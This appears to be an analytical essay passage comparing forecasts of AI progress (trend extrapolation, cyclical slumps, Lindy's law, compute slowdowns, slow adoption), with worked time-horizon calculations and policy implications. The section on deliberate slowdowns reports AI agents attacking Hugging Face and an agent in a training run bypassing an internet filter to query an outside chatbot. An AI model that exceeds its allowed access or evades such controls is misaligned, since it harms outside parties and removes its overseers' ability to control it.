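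On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The announcement is partly a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

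A doubled pace is also limited evidence for Forethought's loop, because better tools could double the speed of research once without causing any further increase. The published estimates for Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about two months, but these were successive measurements of the same change as new models came in. If r is above 1, the pace should keep rising after AI takes over the research, even without more chips. A constant pace throughout 2027, at twice the old rate, would instead resemble the break of 2024, when the slope changed once and then stayed constant.

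## What a cyclical reading would change in expectations about AI

Forecasters who extend the faster trend of 2024 and those who expect AI to speed up its own research both assume that AI development will continue without a long interruption. On a cyclical reading, the present boom will end in a slump. How much this changes a forecast depends mainly on whether the slump starts before or after AI reaches the capability being forecast.

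### The same horizon under three assumptions

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours on 1 March. To reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, it would have to grow 125-fold, which takes 6.97 doublings.

- With a steady doubling time of four months, this takes 27.9 months, until late June 2028.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in one version of the *AI 2027* forecast, it takes 40 × (1 − 0.9^6.97) = 20.8 months, until late November 2027.
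- If the horizon doubles every four months until January 2028, stops growing for five years and then resumes its old pace, it stays at 724 hours until January 2033 and reaches 2,000 in late June of that year.

Five years is slightly shorter than the first AI winter. The next table uses the same four-month doubling and five-year halt but varies when the halt begins.

| Halt begins | Horizon during the halt | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
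|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 91 hours | June 2033 |
| January 2028 | 724 hours | June 2033 |
| July 2028 | 2,048 hours | June 2028 |
| January 2029 | about 5,800 hours | June 2028 |

Under the steady forecast, a five-year halt delays the 2,000-hour threshold only if it begins before late June 2028, and the delay is then the full five years. If doubling times shrink, the horizon passes 2,000 hours about five weeks before January 2028, so a halt beginning that month would come too late to delay it. A slump after the threshold could still delay its expected effects, such as faster research.

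Assuming a complete halt is also pessimistic, since chess programs improved at their usual rate through both AI winters. If the doubling time instead tripled to a year from January 2028, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in June 2029, only a year later than with no slowdown.

The possibility of a slump can delay the average forecast date without changing the median. Suppose a forecaster who would otherwise predict June 2028 sees a 30% chance that a five-year halt begins before then. The average date becomes a year and a half later, but the median stays at June 2028 because seven outcomes in ten are unaffected. The median would move to 2033 only if the forecaster thought such a halt more likely than not.

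### The odds that the trend ends soon

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-authored *AI 2027*, uses only the trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

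The figure follows from one assumption, that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is a years old and will last L years in total, the fraction a/L is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within r years if L is less than a + r, which means that a/L is greater than a/(a + r). The probability of this is

1 − a/(a + r) = r/(a + r).

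If a trend has lasted a years, the formula gives a probability of r/(a + r) that it will end within the next r years. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the probability of ending within two more years is 2/9, or 22%. The probability of ending within seven more years is one half, so "another seven years" is the median remaining life. The average remaining life is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

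Under Lindy's law, a trend becomes less likely to end soon as it gets older, whereas a boom in a cycle becomes more likely to end soon because it builds up debts, excess capacity and inflated promises. For comparison, suppose AI booms last 12.5 years on average, with a standard deviation of three years.

| Age of the boom in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, Lindy's law | The same, cycle |
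|---|---|---|
| 7 years, counted from 2019 | 22% | 9% |
| 14 years, counted from 2012 | 12.5% | 61% |

Whether Lindy's law or the cycle gives the more reassuring forecast depends on when the AI boom began. If it began in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest, Lindy's law is reassuring and the cycle is alarming. The cycle is the more reassuring of the two if the boom began in 2019.

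The average of 12.5 years comes from the two earlier booms, which by the usual dates lasted 18 years (1956 to 1974) and 7 years (1980 to 1987). The standard deviation of three years is invented, and two booms are far too few to estimate it reliably. If the logarithms of boom lengths follow a bell curve, the standard formula for predicting a third case from two gives a 50% chance that a third boom lasts between 5 and 25 years. The 95% range runs from three hours to about 370,000 years. Anyone who claims to know that the present boom is due to end therefore needs evidence other than the lengths of the earlier ones, such as the companies' finances.

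Most people began to study the AI trend because it had become spectacular, not at a random moment as Lindy's law assumes. Alexander's rule also covers any change in the trend's shape, including a speed-up. The four-month doubling in the worked forecast belongs to the faster trend that began around April 2024, which was only two and a half years old in October 2026. By the same formula, that trend has about a 40% chance of speeding up or slowing down before June 2028.

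Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who have no model of what drives AI progress. He prefers to forecast from data centres, spending and algorithms, and he asks sceptics who reject both approaches what they rely on instead. Several forecasters who expect a slowdown have answered that question.

### Slowing without a slump

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the growth of computing power. In their model the horizon depends on the computing power used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. If computing power grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into growth at a proportional rate, and so

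growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of computing power then halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, flattening somewhat at the top. They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. This delayed the forecast date of a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80% success.

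Those dates already look too late. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, doubling every four months, would reach one month in April 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would affect only longer horizons. If it halved the growth rate from January 2028, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in December 2028, six months later than without the slowdown. The model also excludes a software explosion by assumption, because extra researchers, human or artificial, don't speed up progress in its main equation.

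*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue grew by a constant percentage each year, it would reach that level in seven to eight years. Since early 2023, however, its revenue had been growing by a roughly constant amount, about $80 billion a year, and at that rate it would take about 250 years.

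Erdil chose a path between exponential and linear growth. He assumes the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with half under linear growth. He cites the internet industry, whose revenue doubled ten times in the 1990s and, by his count, at most twice since then after inflation, though his upper figure implies nearly three doublings. His median forecast is that remote work will be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

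Nvidia's revenue growth hasn't slowed yet. Its quarterly revenue rose 106% in a year, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Annualized, the increase is almost $200 billion, about two and a half times the linear pace. But Erdil's forecast covers decades, so one more doubling is weak evidence against it.

Erdil did not apply his rule to time horizons, but doing so shows that a mild slowdown that never ends can delay a threshold longer than a severe slump followed by a full recovery. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, each doubling takes 43% longer than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of four months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in September 2034, more than a year later than with the five-year halt.

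Erdil doesn't expect the slowdown to be permanent, either. He thinks broad automation will eventually let the economy grow explosively by producing more chips, data and power as well as more research. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, software progress alone speeds up tenfold for at least a few months.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in AI progress (*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Developers have made AI more capable largely by multiplying the computing power they use, and Ord thinks this source of progress will become about half as important. In February 2026 he expected little slowing that year, because he still saw room for two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models.

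If extra computing power had supplied two-thirds of progress, halving its contribution would slow the overall pace by a third and raise the doubling time from four months to six. If this slowdown began in January 2027, it would delay the 2,000-hour horizon to March 2029. Ord adds that METR's chart might not show the slowdown, because developers can keep raising the horizon by spending more on each task. He also allows that new methods might keep arriving, which would make progress a series of S-curves, like Moore's law. Unlike cyclical theorists, he gives no reason why a slow period would produce the next method.

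### Slow effects from fast capabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep growing quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to change the economy over decades. A new capability has to become a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better models do little to speed up the last two steps. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they recount that when people asked them what 2027 would look like, they replied that it would look much like 2025.

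There is some evidence for the delay between a new capability and its widespread use. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan, who cites figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used the reasoning models on a given day, although the models had been available for almost a year. In late 2026 Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasted OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts with the chatbot at the columnist's bank, which still couldn't sort out a money transfer.

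If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the horizon could reach 2,000 hours in June 2028 and most workplaces would change little that year. A slump in AI investment would also matter less, because companies would still be adopting existing capabilities for years. Perez's golden age also depends on delayed adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain the delay without a crash.

Their position on self-improving AI has softened. In 2025 they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break in progress, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but by allowing this exception, he concedes that a threshold of the kind *AI 2027* describes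 could make the historical comparison fail.

Expert panels also lean towards slow change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, was 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

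Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site that uses its own definition, listed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system in July 2026. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

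The panel's median date of 2050 could reflect either slow, steady progress or fast progress interrupted by two slumps. To measure how strongly panellists believe in a cycle, the organisers would have to ask them how likely AI investment is to fall sharply before general intelligence arrives, and how likely it is to recover.

### Slowdowns by choice

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work because of their systems' behavior. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

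On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, covering training, evaluation and any use with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

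These pauses fit none of the three assumptions. A forecaster who extends a trend leaves them out, and the usual threshold models predict that progress would speed up just when the pauses occurred. A cyclical theorist expects slowdowns, but ones caused by disappointed investors or a shortage of money. OpenAI had enough money but stopped because its systems were too capable for its safeguards. This is arguably half of a cycle, since the boom caused the pause, but the pause ends when developers have better safeguards, and it doesn't make computing power cheap for new users as a crash would.

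A pause should also delay progress less than a slump of the same length. Developers cancel chip orders in a slump, but deliveries continue during a pause, so a developer that stops for six months can restart with more computing power than it had before. If every leading developer paused for six months from January 2027 and made up none of the lost time, the 2,000-hour horizon would arrive in December 2028 instead of June. A pause by one company might not delay it at all if its rivals carried on.

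AI chief executives disagree about whether the industry should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Forecasters cannot predict the outcome of such a negotiation from economic time series.

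### Comfort and alarm

*Anti-Agentic Theories of History* objects that people use cyclical theories to console themselves, for instance by assuming that automation always meets resistance and always turns out well, and then stop trying to affect the outcome. Its cautionary example is the late Western Han dynasty in ancient China, when many court officials took economic trouble as a sign that the dynasty's cycle was ending and went over to a usurper. The restored Han later executed them.

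The essay grants that this has no bearing on whether a cyclical theory is true. But this is still a useful warning about the worked forecast, because people who expect a slump may count on it for extra time without knowing when it will start.

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor lists a century of predicted technological catastrophes, from bombers in the 1930s to fallout, overpopulation and nuclear winter. He argues that large audiences want such predictions, and that campaigners go from saying a catastrophe is "possible in principle" to saying it will happen "soon". In his account, people lose interest after waiting twenty or thirty years. He applies this pattern to AI but accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits.

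Landau-Taylor's history is also a cyclical theory, about fears instead of technologies, and it can comfort people in the same way. The record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Five dangers that each had a 10% chance of ending in disaster would all pass harmlessly 59% of the time, and if one had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to count the predictions. *AI is not normal technology* similarly suggests that the calm view is popular mainly because people, including the author, would like it to be true. Such motives are a reason to check a forecaster's arithmetic more carefully, but they don't show which forecast is right.

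### What each reading advises

Someone who expects a threshold around the end of 2027 has to prepare before it, because each later step would leave less time than the last. This expectation favours spending on safety research now and restricting the most dangerous work before anyone has shown harm. Anthropic argues that methods for securing and monitoring AI systems become much more important if the systems can build their own successors. Investors who expect the threshold have reason to pay a very high price for a share in the leading developers, but they would lose heavily if it doesn't come.

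When progress is steadily exponential, people can plan by date, but legislation usually moves too slowly to keep up. If a law takes two years to pass and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows 64-fold before the law passes. Lawmakers would therefore do better to tie duties to measured capabilities than to descriptions of current systems. Investors can also plan by date if they allow for the wide errors that Farmer and Lafond found in extrapolations from short records.

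A cyclical reading is most useful for financial decisions. If AI investment is cyclical, companies should avoid taking on long-term debt to buy short-lived chips, and should keep enough cash to rent or buy cheap capacity after a crash. Governments and foundations should fund safety research for several years at a time, so that researchers don't leave the field when the boom ends. Perez's turning point is also a reason to prepare regulation in advance, since a crash can create the political support to pass it. But a cyclical reading is no reason to wait for the crash, because AI may cross the important thresholds first.

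Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They argue against trying to keep powerful models from spreading. Freely downloadable models trail the best ones by months, so restrictions would delay that spread only briefly and would have to become ever stricter.

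These measures would be useful under every forecast in this comparison, which is a strong argument for them. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt, and that the American government is bad at the coordination resilience requires. If the threshold comes in late 2027, a programme begun in late 2026 would have about a year before it. In that case, restrictions that delay a dangerous capability by a few months would be worth more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

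Preparing too late could also do more harm than preparing too early. If a government prepares for 2028 and progress slumps, it will have spent some money early and may have to revise rules that no longer fit. A government that expects a slump and prepares for 2033 could be five years late if the slump doesn't come.

### Signs before 2028

Future values of the time horizon will tell some of the forecasts apart, provided METR's newer and longer tasks can measure them. The table continues the worked example with rounded figures.

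| Assumption | Horizon in March 2027 | Horizon in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 170 hours | 3,100 hours |
| Steady four-month doubling | 130 hours | 720 hours |
| Each doubling 43% longer | 80 hours | 170 hours |

In March 2027, the top two figures will be too close to tell apart, given METR's usual uncertainty of a factor of two. By January 2028, each figure will be more than four times the one below it, a gap that even a rough measurement should detect. If a halt is forecast to begin that month, the forecast is identical to the steady one until then, so earlier measurements of the horizon can't be used to predict the halt.

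Spending and chip orders might help distinguish a slump from a deliberate pause. In a slump, investors would refuse new funding, data-centre companies would cancel orders, and the largest training runs would stop growing before the time horizon (the length of tasks AI can complete) flattened. In a deliberate pause, the time horizon could flatten while chip orders continued. Even a clear bust in 2027 would confirm only the first half of a cycle. To confirm the second half, the bust would have to help start another period of fast progress, which nobody is likely to see before the 2030s.

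A slowdown in the growth of computing power may provide the best test of the threshold reading. OpenAI's spending plans implied in 2025 that this growth would slow around 2028. If it does, the model of Whitfill and colleagues predicts that the growth of time horizons will slow in proportion. If horizons keep growing at the old rate or faster for at least a year after the slowdown, better software must be making up the difference, as Forethought's feedback loop requires.
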